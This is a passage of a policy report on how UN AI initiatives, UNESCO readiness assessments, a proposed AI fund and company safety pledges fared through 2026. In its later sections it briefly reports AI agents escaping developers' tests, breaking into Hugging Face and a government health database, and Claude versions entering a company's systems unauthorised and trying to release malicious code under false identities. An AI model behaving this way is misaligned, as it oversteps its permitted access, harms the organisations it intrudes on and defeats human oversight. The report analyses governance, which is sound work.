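UNESCO's 193 member states unanimously adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation is not binding, but it is more specific than the General Assembly's texts on AI. States agreed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), and that humans should make life-and-death decisions. They also agreed that a person or organisation must always be accountable for what an AI system does.

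Several governments that conduct mass surveillance of their own citizens joined that consensus, so it is poor evidence that states meant to comply. The United States took no part because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

Under the Recommendation, developers should test systems that might threaten human rights before releasing them. But it predates ChatGPT by a year, has no specific provisions for general-purpose models, and does not cover agents that escape their operators' control.

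States also asked UNESCO for a way to find out where they stood. UNESCO launched its Readiness Assessment Methodology in Prague on 13 December 2022, together with a companion tool for judging the ethics of a single AI system. UNESCO staff and a group of outside experts had turned the Recommendation into indicators, according to UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*. An assessment goes roughly like this:

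1. The government and UNESCO agree on who will do what, and a local consultant or research group takes on the work.
2. The team answers a long questionnaire about the country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure.
3. It consults officials, companies, academics and campaigners. India's team heard from more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).
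4. It writes a report with recommendations, and the government decides what to do about them.

Donors provide some of the money for this. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, supported India's report, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

UNESCO promised to support more than 50 countries (ITEdgeNews, *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*), and it has roughly kept that promise. Índice Latam, which tracks AI in Latin America, counts about 50 countries working with UNESCO's readiness assessment method, including 14 in its own region. That count includes countries at any stage, so fewer have finished their reports. Chile, India, Bangladesh and Cambodia have finished theirs, while Kazakhstan began only in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches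 UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

Some of the findings are basic. Cambodia had no finalised national AI strategy and its institutions were fragmented, according to the summary in OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). Officials would already have known they had no strategy, but a published UNESCO report may help a small ministry make its case to the finance ministry.

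### What Chile did next

Chile was the first country to complete the assessment and publish its report. Foresight, a Chilean consulting firm contracted by UNESCO, did the work with the government in four phases in less than a year. In May 2024 the government published an updated national AI policy and sent Congress a bill that sorts uses of AI by risk, bans the worst and sets duties for the high-risk ones. A UNESCO expert told Índice Latam that the organisation holds up Chile and Uruguay as examples for the rest of the world.

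Chile was already working on AI policy, so the sequence of events does not by itself show that UNESCO prompted the government's bill. Chile adopted its first national AI policy in October 2021, a month before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation, and members of Congress introduced their own AI bill in April 2023. The risk categories in the government's bill look much more like those in the European Union's AI Act than like anything UNESCO wrote. The government's bill was still in the lower house a year after its introduction.

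Chile is a good example of uptake because the government took part, published the findings and acted on the same subjects soon afterwards. It is doubtful that the assessment caused any of this. Comparing countries would raise the same problem, because the governments that volunteer for an assessment are already interested in AI policy.

### Three UN routes to one strategy

Like UNESCO, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) assesses countries, using its own method, the AI Landscape Assessment. It completed 26 of these assessments between 2024 and 2026 and had ten more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026).

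In September 2026 Gill's office, ODET, added a third product, the Blueprint for National AI Strategies. This interactive platform guides a government from a first mandate to an adopted and costed strategy (UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, 2026). Its first user is Lesotho, a small mountain country in southern Africa, where energy and water limit how much computing the country can host.

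A government might reasonably use all three in turn, but its few AI specialists might then spend their time answering similar questions from three parts of the UN. The agencies sometimes work together. For example, UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) presents UNESCO's Recommendation as its starting point.

The programme for the Blueprint's launch listed a panellist from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and a moderator from Microsoft's data centre business. Both companies sell what a country without computing power would need to buy. The critics in Tech Policy Press who feared that a UN fund would make poorer countries dependent on foreign firms also argued that how a state should get computing power and attract private investment is a political question, even when the UN treats it as a scientific one. The guest list does not prove the critics right,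 but governments should get a second opinion on any purchase the Blueprint recommends.

The three tools cover a country's own laws, skills and infrastructure. This is sensible for most governments, since companies in other countries build the frontier models. None of the tools gives a country the means to test these models.

### A $3 billion fund that does not exist

In the Compact, states had asked Guterres for voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity. He replied in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), in which he proposed a Global Fund for AI.

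The proposal is based on a five-tier ranking of countries. Tier 0 countries have little expertise, weak connections and unstable electricity, and most have no AI strategy. Tier 1 countries have basic computing in universities or ministries and a few pilot projects. Tier 4 countries have developers that train large models. Private investors and lenders rarely finance AI in the two lowest tiers because the returns are too low for the risk. The fund would therefore spend mainly there and try to lift a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years.

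The target has grown as the proposal has moved from one UN document to the next, though the sums cover different periods:

| Date | Where the figure appeared | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | First full draft of the Compact | $100 million in 2025 |
| September 2024 | Advisory Body's final report | $350 million to $1 billion a year |
| July 2025 | Guterres's financing report | $1 billion to $3 billion to begin with |
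| February 2026 | Guterres's speech in New Delhi | $3 billion |

Guterres told the New Delhi audience that the fund's $3 billion target was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations text of the speech. That is true of the very largest companies. The target is also 1.5% of total AI investment, which doubled to $200 billion between 2022 and 2025, according to a figure quoted in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #64 Local AI Policy Pathways for Sustainable Digital Economies*. Most of that investment is private.

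Guterres counted 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island countries. Splitting $3 billion equally among them would give each about $33 million, which could pay for a national centre, some machines and several years of training. According to the Advisory Body, one company in the global South had spent more than twice that amount on a single training run.

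#### Where the money was to come from

Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding. Guterres also suggested less common ideas, including bonds, debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI, and a voluntary contribution by large technology platforms of 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion from that contribution would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy, at the lower rate.

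Two of his precedents are weaker than they look because they depend on legally required payments. Unitaid, a global health organisation, has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets, but the charge is compulsory in France, the main source of that money. Gavi, which finances immunisation in poor countries, can sell vaccine bonds because donor governments sign legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. Investors would not lend against pledges that donors could withdraw.

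The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is the better precedent. It relies on voluntary contributions and has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. But it addressed an emergency donors could see, could report its results in lives saved, and received about a third of its money from the United States. An AI fund has no such measure of success, and the US government opposes most of what the UN does on AI.

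#### What has been pledged

In July 2026 the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) still called for "the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI". At the same meeting, the Group of 77 asked states to put the financing options into operation. The November summit in Bridgetown ended with an appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity, but Xinhua reported no sums. As far as the public record shows, nobody had pledged or paid anything to the fund by early December.

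The UN's own tracker, however, has only one milestone on its page for this commitment, *Objective 5.9*. Guterres was to submit his report by 25 September 2025, and the status is "Completed".

A much smaller fund does exist. The Digital Cooperation Fund, which Gill chairs, opened in 2023 to pay for joint UN projects on digital technology. By March 2026 it had $8.6 million in total commitments, according to its *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). That is less than 1% of the lower figure Guterres proposed for the AI fund, and it has to cover open-source software, digital identity and payment systems, and work with mayors as well as AI. The listed donors are governments and philanthropies, not AI companies. On AI, the fund has mainly paid to keep experts and governments engaged while states negotiated the scientific panel and the Dialogue, and it is now raising money for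 both.

Others have announced far larger sums for AI. Guterres's report mentions a $60 billion fund for Africa and €200 billion of investment launched by the European Union, both in early 2025. He cautioned that several such announcements did not identify the source of the money. By his count, 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might get nothing even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent.

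### Nearly thirty centres

The capacity network has made more progress than the fund, probably because joining costs states little. Guterres invited states to offer existing or new centres to a UN-supported network. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia, Kenya, China, Trinidad and Tobago, India and Kazakhstan said they would offer centres, according to Saudi Gazette. The network formally opened on 5 July 2026 at World Trade Organization headquarters in Geneva, the day before the Dialogue.

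The network covered 19 countries and nearly 30 centres and organisations at its launch, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). The centre, part of Fudan University in Shanghai, is China's member. It lists signatories from Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Viet Nam, along with the African Union. The list does not include the United States or Trinidad and Tobago, which was one of the first six.

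Several members take credit for the idea. The Fudan centre says it led the planning of the interim secretariat and the drafting of the rules, and developed the network with partners in Senegal, India and elsewhere. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, traces the network to a UNESCO-sponsored centre in Riyadh, the Saudi data authority and Kenya. This competition may help the network, since governments tend to fund projects they can claim as their own.

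Members of the network bring their own institutions, and none of the accounts of its launch mentions a common budget. The Shanghai city government supports the Fudan centre. Germany's foreign ministry nominated the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), an independent research institute in Berlin. HIIG (2026) describes the network as being in an "early, constitutive phase" and says its own work is to help set up structures and procedures and to train local experts to assess what AI applications do for the common good.

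Neither institute reports how many people have been trained or how many projects have been completed, which is normal for a network that was five months old in December. It will become clear over the next year whether the centres do anything together that they would not have done separately.

#### Sharing computers

HIIG says that members pool computing capacity, data sets, models and expertise. The amount of computing power they have contributed is not public. Four months after the launch, participants in Bridgetown were still proposing that governments, businesses and philanthropies create regional pools of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. In August, *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, had suggested "compute coalitions", in which interested countries would combine their machines and expertise to depend less on the leading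 AI powers. It gave the EU's plan for AI infrastructure as the obvious example.

The EU is hard to copy because it has a common budget, courts that can settle disputes over who pays, and members rich enough to buy the chips. A regional computing pool in West Africa or the Caribbean would need a host with reliable electricity, an agreement on whose jobs run first, and access to advanced chips, whose export the United States controls.

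A pool of this kind would suit universities and start-ups that want to adapt an existing model to a local language. Members' researchers could also use it to check how well a published model's safeguards work in their own languages, which the scientific panel has identified as a weak point. It would provide far less computing power than members would need to train a frontier model.

### The standards exchange

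At least part of the AI standards exchange exists. In July 2025, the three main international standards bodies, ITU, ISO and IEC, launched a searchable database of AI standards at AI for Good, the summit ITU has held in Geneva since 2017. The database is the register the Advisory Body had proposed as one part of the exchange.

It brings together documents that were scattered across several catalogues, which should save time for a regulator with a small staff. ITU's standards are free, but ISO and IEC sell most of theirs, and for a ministry in a poor country the price may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right standard.

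A regulator adopting a definition from the exchange, or a company changing its practice because of a standard it found there, would show that the exchange was being used, but neither would be easy to trace. Companies were already using the best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, before the database opened. Published in December 2023, it sets out how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation has to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct its mistakes, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, six months before the launch.

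That standard is also an example of how little the exchange currently offers on frontier AI. The auditor checks the company's procedures and does not test whether its model can hide its abilities, get out of a restricted network or help someone build a weapon. A developer could earn the certificate honestly and still have agents that break into another company's systems. ISO and IEC have other documents on testing, such as on how robust a neural network is when its inputs change slightly, but these were written for narrower systems.

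The most important tests for frontier models come from developers, groups such as METR, and a few government institutes. These tests change every few months as models become too capable for them, while an international standard usually takes about three years. Standards bodies could more usefully standardize what changes slowly, such as what a developer must record about a test, how much access an outside tester gets, and how to report an incident. Bogantes, the Costa Rican minister, asked for much the same in Geneva.

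Schoemaker (2026), who works at the UN's own university, argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that "standards encode the assumptions of whoever writes them", while others have to adapt. The winning technology may simply have arrived first. If he is right, a better catalogue mostly helps countries to comply with rules they did not write. The South Centre wants developing countries to take part in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks.

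### People trained and events held

ITU counted more than 11,000 participants at its 2025 summit. Its AI Skills Coalition, an online platform for AI courses, had 50 partners by mid-2025. The Digital Cooperation Fund reports more than 1,000 people from 75 countries at a week of meetings on open-source software. These figures measure output, but not whether anything changed as a result.

Some UN bodies draw much stronger conclusions from such numbers. The rector of the United Nations University said its AI network had demonstrated that cooperation is "an effective mechanism to reduce global inequalities" in AI. The evidence in United Nations University's *UNU Global AI Network Releases 2025 Report* includes contributions to a book series, a forum in Shanghai on music, AI and health, and a membership that is 72% from the global South. The membership figure shows who joined, but inequality in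 AI could still have grown.

The Digital Cooperation Fund's annual report says that nine countries are implementing its safeguards for digital identity and payment systems and that 16 more have asked for help. Elsewhere the report refers to "25 governments now building against the Framework", a figure that appears to include the 16 that have only asked for help.

The oddest figure comes from Guterres's financing report, which claims that more than 87% of graduates of a German training course for officials "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". One official cannot implement a national strategy, and by the report's own count, 59% of UN members had no strategy in 2024. The figure probably means that most graduates worked for governments that later adopted one. Those governments may well have sent officials on the course because they were already preparing a strategy.

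To show that the help had an effect, an evaluator would have to measure what a ministry or university could do before the help arrived and again two or three years later, and compare it with similar places that got none. Randomly choosing which applicants go first would make the comparison fairer, and costs almost nothing when a programme has more applicants than places. No independent evaluation of this sort appears to exist for the readiness assessments, the network or the standards exchange.

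Guterres proposed something close to this for the fund, with independent evaluations during projects, open data, a yearly public report on changes in countries' abilities, and some grants that depended on results. UN agencies could apply the same rules to the courses and assessments they already run.

### What developing countries say

Developing countries have made the same complaint more bluntly. The South Centre told the Geneva meeting that good intentions were no longer enough and asked for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". It added that access to AI without the ability to use it is not inclusion. More contentiously, it wanted states to treat training data as a sovereign resource and to make technology transfer mandatory, which goes well beyond the "mutually agreed terms" that states accepted in 2024.

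The Group of 77 praised the new UN bodies and said they now had to produce results. It wanted help to go beyond "isolated training activities" and strengthen universities, regulators and research centres. It would judge success by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. That is a better test than the UN's own milestone for financing, and the fund has so far failed it.

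Two civil society coalitions were less patient, writing in a joint statement published by the African digital policy organisation CIPESA (2026) that AI had consolidated "the neocolonial structures of development", with a handful of American and Chinese companies in control. In their view, a fund that helped poor countries buy from those companies would add to the problem.

In speeches at the UN in September 2026, most governments in the global South remained much more positive than richer countries about what AI could do for development, according to a brief described in South Centre's *AI Governance*. They asked again for access, financing and capacity building, after nearly four years of UN assessments and more than two years of proposals for a fund.

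## 2024–2026: What governments and AI companies took up

Nearly every government has allowed the UN's texts on AI to pass, and 163 delegations went to Geneva, but neither requires much of a government. A citation in a law, a strategy or a company's policy is better evidence of uptake, though it can also have no practical effect. A citation matters when it assigns a task, sets a date or settles a definition.

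### UN texts in other governments' documents

An early reference to the Compact came in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Dozens of countries "reaffirmed their commitment" to start the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, as outlined in the Compact, and to keep other efforts from duplicating them, according to the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The signatories had already made this promise, but talks on the two bodies had begun in New York a few weeks earlier, and repeating it may have made it slightly more awkward for them to stall.

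China has made slightly stronger written commitments. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, it promised to carry out the Compact and supported both new bodies. It was already backing the UN process by then, so the plan confirms an existing position.

In the American resolution of March 2024, the Assembly encouraged states to have AI systems tested before release. The US government has since arranged such tests with five developers through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Tanner and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. But in November 2023, four months before the resolution, Washington had already announced the institute that became this centre, so the resolution described what the United States was already planning. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which gives the government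 up to 30 days of early access to the strongest models, does not directly mention testing.

The Scientific Panel's report has had some use as a source of ideas. At the private discussion on 23 July, experts said it had given the UN an account of AI that went beyond capacity building into safety and security. They also said different forums were converging on the same list of risks, and credited this partly to the panel and partly to the International AI Safety Report. This is a limited form of use, and the experts' comments were reported anonymously.

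A missing citation to the UN is weak evidence that governments have rejected it, because governments sometimes leave out their own initiatives too. In May 2026, G7 ministers updated the Hiroshima process, the group's reporting scheme for AI developers. A month later, the G7 leaders adopted nine declarations in Évian and did not mention the scheme in any of them.

### The American coalitions

The United States, which voted against the Scientific Panel in February 2026, has put its effort into groups of its own. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica to secure supplies of chips, rare earths and other things AI depends on. Members sign a non-binding declaration. In the text published by the Lithuanian government, they encourage partnerships in many areas, from minerals to "frontier foundation models". Ten partners joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, including Germany,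 the Netherlands and the European Union, bringing the total to 24.

At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories want a "pro-growth regulatory environment", more private investment in data centres, and joint exports of their "AI stack", meaning the chips, networks and models that a country would otherwise buy separately. The statement does not mention the UN or include any promise to check models for dangerous abilities.

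Pax Silica has money, unlike the UN's proposed fund. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, using money from the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises chipmaking. The planned platform would verify the origin of chip and mineral shipments and speed them through customs, starting with Panama's ports. A single $50 million agreement would be worth almost six times the total commitments to the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund in March.

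Governments do not seem to regard Pax Silica and the UN process as alternatives. Costa Rica and El Salvador both joined Pax Silica ten days before the Geneva Dialogue opened. Costa Rica and Spain had led the UN talks, and El Salvador's ambassador was about to co-chair the Dialogue.

Pax Silica mostly concerns who makes and supplies AI hardware, while the UN bodies study AI and discuss how to govern it. They overlap on capacity building, where a small country can now seek investment and equipment from Washington that the UN has not been able to provide. Pax Silica therefore competes with the UN for the attention of finance and technology ministers, though probably not for that of diplomats in New York.

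### China's organisation in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization is closer to the UN in form. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), as well as Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African states (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Seven more had signed by the end of the month: Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam (Fudan University, 2026).

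The Chinese ministry describes the new organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing. But the General Assembly does not control the organisation's budget or mandate, and China hosts the headquarters.

PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents the world as facing a choice between a Chinese path based on open-source models and development and an American path based on export controls. Several countries have declined to choose, including Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later.

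Formally, the Shanghai organisation complements the UN track, and China has consistently called the UN the main channel for governing AI. But the two will compete for the same officials, training programmes and donors, since the Shanghai organisation also focuses largely on helping developing countries adopt AI. The risk for the UN is greatest after May 2027, because the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, while the Shanghai organisation has a treaty and a headquarters and is built to last. If the Assembly let the Dialogue lapse, developing countries that wanted a regular place to discuss AI would find one in Shanghai.

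Neither coalition has yet taken any work on frontier AI risk away from the UN. The Chinese ministry lists "safe" development among the organisation's aims but mentions no duties for developers, and the American partnership has none either.

### Who endorsed the Compact

Companies have been able to endorse the Compact since December 2024. The UN's tracker, *Follow-up and review action 3*, set a target of 1,000 endorsements by the end of 2025. The UN's public list dated 31 December 2024 had just under 400 names. They included the chip designer Arm, the Japanese technology group NTT Data, the Russian security firm Kaspersky and the Wikimedia Foundation, along with many charities and small consultancies and a few private individuals.

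The list of the Compact's endorsers did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI, Alibaba or DeepSeek. It did include the International Chamber of Commerce and the US Council for International Business, so some large firms have not endorsed the Compact themselves but belong to an association that has. A developer may have signed since, but the tracker still lists the target as "in progress". It gives the same status to an online platform for displaying endorsers' commitments, which was also due by the end of 2025.

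Endorsing the Compact commits a company to nothing specific, so objections to its content probably don't explain the absences. The companies were willing to make other voluntary pledges. Three days after states adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, the European Commission announced that OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were among the first 100 signatories of its AI Pact, as Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews. That pact is also voluntary, but it helps companies prepare for the EU's AI Act, which they will have to obey to sell in Europe.

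On the margins of the General Assembly's session in New York that month, the US State Department launched a partnership whose stated purpose was to use AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI joined and promised to invest, according to GovConExec's *Eight Companies Commit to Invest in AI-Related Initiatives*.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

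Frontier companies have been more willing to join a UN body than to sign a UN text. On 2 July 2026, ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include Jack Clark of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and James Manyika of Google, who had co-chaired the Advisory Body. IT Edge News also lists Kazakhstan's AI minister and the presidents of Estonia and Iceland.

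Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) describes the AI for Good Global Commission as an attempt to connect the executives who build advanced AI with politicians from around the world. According to Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026), its members will "help define practical pathways" to greater trust and wider access. ITU's published priorities include infrastructure and skills in developing countries and faster use of AI on global problems. The commission's first meeting, on 8 July, focused on the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

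The model is the Broadband Commission, which ITU and UNESCO have run for more than 15 years to track internet access and encourage investment in it. Such a commission advises and lobbies. Membership takes some of an executive's time at Anthropic or Google, but does not require either company to test or release its AI models differently.

The commission's industry members also have something to sell. The researcher Bradley McNeil warns that poorer countries may come to depend on foreign firms. In Tech Policy Press, he argues that spreading AI quickly and reducing the power of the companies that dominate it are different goals, and that the UN pursues the first while voicing concern about those companies' power. The commission fits his description well. A government without electricity for a data centre might reasonably answer that it would rather depend on foreign firms than go without AI.

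### The child safety pledge

Guterres proposed his AI Child Safety Pledge on the opening day of the Geneva Dialogue. Companies would have to prove that any system children can use is safe, have zero tolerance for sexual abuse, and connect a child who shows signs of distress with help. He compared the safety requirement to the one for medicine, which must be proven safe before it reaches a child, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a report from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe.

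There appears to be no public list of companies that have signed the pledge. The day after the pledge, French officials launched a coalition on children's rights and AI, with members including Austria, Brazil, Canada and El Salvador. They said the pledge would "find its place within the coalition's work", according to the French foreign ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection*.

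Companies signed a charter on safer AI for children at the Paris Peace Forum in November. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* announces that the company signed it and gave $2 million to the coalition's research network. Researchers keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive results. Dozens of countries backed a declaration on the same subject, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

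The charter is the closest example of companies taking up a UN proposal on AI, but its connection to that proposal is weak. France had already made child protection online a priority of its G7 presidency, and the G7 leaders called for a safer digital space for minors in June, three weeks before Guterres spoke. OpenAI does not mention his pledge and presents the signing as a continuation of its own campaign for global standards. The charter, as OpenAI describes it, is also milder than Guterres's demand. He wanted proof that a system is safe before children use it, while the charter offers shared principles and a programme to measure the harm.

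### What companies promised in Seoul

Frontier developers made their first detailed international safety promises at the Seoul summit of May 2024, outside the UN. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training and at deployment, and to set thresholds for risks they considered intolerable, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough.

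The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and the deadline helped prompt Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to publish their first ones that month. All three referred to the Seoul commitments by name. In 2025, METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks, while 20 companies had signed the commitments by then. Zhipu AI was not among the twelve.

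New documents appeared on time, and their publishers gave the Seoul promise as a reason. If uptake is measured by traceable citations, this is better evidence than anything the UN can show on frontier AI.

It is unclear how much the promises restrained companies. Each company wrote its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without at first publishing a safety report. The Deccan Herald opinion column *Paris summit’s AI pinky promises aren’t enough* quoted the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who thought governments should have used the Paris summit to turn the commitments into requirements to test models and share the results.

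The break-in at Hugging Face is the most damaging evidence against the commitments, since it shows that a company can publish a framework on time and still run its tests carelessly. OpenAI had promised in Seoul to assess risks throughout a model's life. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the incident. According to the report, executives had pressed for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks.

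### Three more sets of promises

In the ten weeks before early December 2026, developers signed three more voluntary agreements.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House in late September. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to give the staff who oversee models enough power to stop the models from hacking other systems, to accept independent audits, and to have an independent committee of the board review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

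The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted. The published lists of signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, and the additional countries are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. Google, Meta, China and the United States are on neither, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussion.

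Developers who signed the Call made two fairly concrete promises:

- They will disclose what their models can do, along with the models' limits and known risks.
- They will build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use.

The words about internal use matter because OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own tests before their release. The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company satisfied with those arrangements could carry on as before. Developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", which means stripping the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, but committed to no particular measure against it.

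CeSIA, a French group that works on AI safety, criticised the Call as weak. It contains no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. In early December it was less than a month old, too recent to tell whether the companies will keep their word. The Seoul experience suggests they are more likely to publish what they promised than to let outsiders judge them.

The third set began when King Charles III invited AI developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland. Two months of negotiation followed, and by early December Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had signed ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises conferences, wrote the framework.

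This is where seven developers stood on the Compact and on three of the other texts:

| Developer | Compact (list of December 2024) | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
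| Zhipu AI | No | Yes | No | No |

### Why they signed there

The governments behind these agreements have powers over companies that the UN lacks. The US government buys AI, controls exports of chips and models, and in June 2026 briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest models. A presidential memorandum that month ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Google and Meta, which did not join the Paris Call, both signed at the White House.

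A voluntary promise can also take the place of a law. Duball describes the White House agreement as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress has been unable to pass. Companies also had reason to want a public statement that autumn, because signing nothing would have looked bad to a judge or an investor. OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic was warning investors in its share prospectus that it might face large and unpredictable legal claims.

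The subject matter was probably a factor too. In the Compact, states asked companies to act on hate speech, discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated content. The Seoul and Paris discussions were about models that might escape human control or help someone build a weapon, the kind of risk these companies' safety teams work on. Those meetings were also small enough for companies to influence the wording, as the phrase about existing arrangements suggests. Only member states could take part in the last stages of negotiating the Compact.

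The companies were still willing to work with the UN. Smith gave the company keynote in Geneva, and Clark and Manyika joined ITU's commission the same week. The companies discussed access to AI at the UN, but took questions of control to their own governments or to a small group of willing ones.

### What the Paris signatories took from the UN

The first commitment in the Paris Call is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and comparable results. Guterres had asked for almost the same thing in Geneva four months earlier, and states had removed a similar aim from the Compact in July 2024. He did not necessarily influence the Call, because governments in the Bletchley series had wanted common tests since 2023.

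The Call gives no UN body a part in the work and does not mention the Scientific Panel, the Compact or the Dialogue. It does mention the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes that test models. The Scientific Panel has one personal connection to the Call through Bengio, who founded LawZero, a safety organisation that is among the Call's supporters.

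The version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) published by the Élysée, the French presidency, lists one UN event among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for the signatories' agreement. That event is the Security Council's meeting on AI of 23 September 2026, which appears alongside the Seoul commitments and the G7's work.

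## Since September 2026: The UN and frontier AI risk

On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned the UN Security Council that humans could lose control of the technology their companies were building. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to agree on a framework for AI risk within a year.

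### The companies go to the Security Council

France held the Council's monthly rotating presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the meeting. He explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an essay for the journal *Le Grand Continent*. His reasons included the break-in at Hugging Face and a set of incidents in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Neither company's models were supposed to have internet access. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every such incident.

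His view gained new support on the day of the meeting, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

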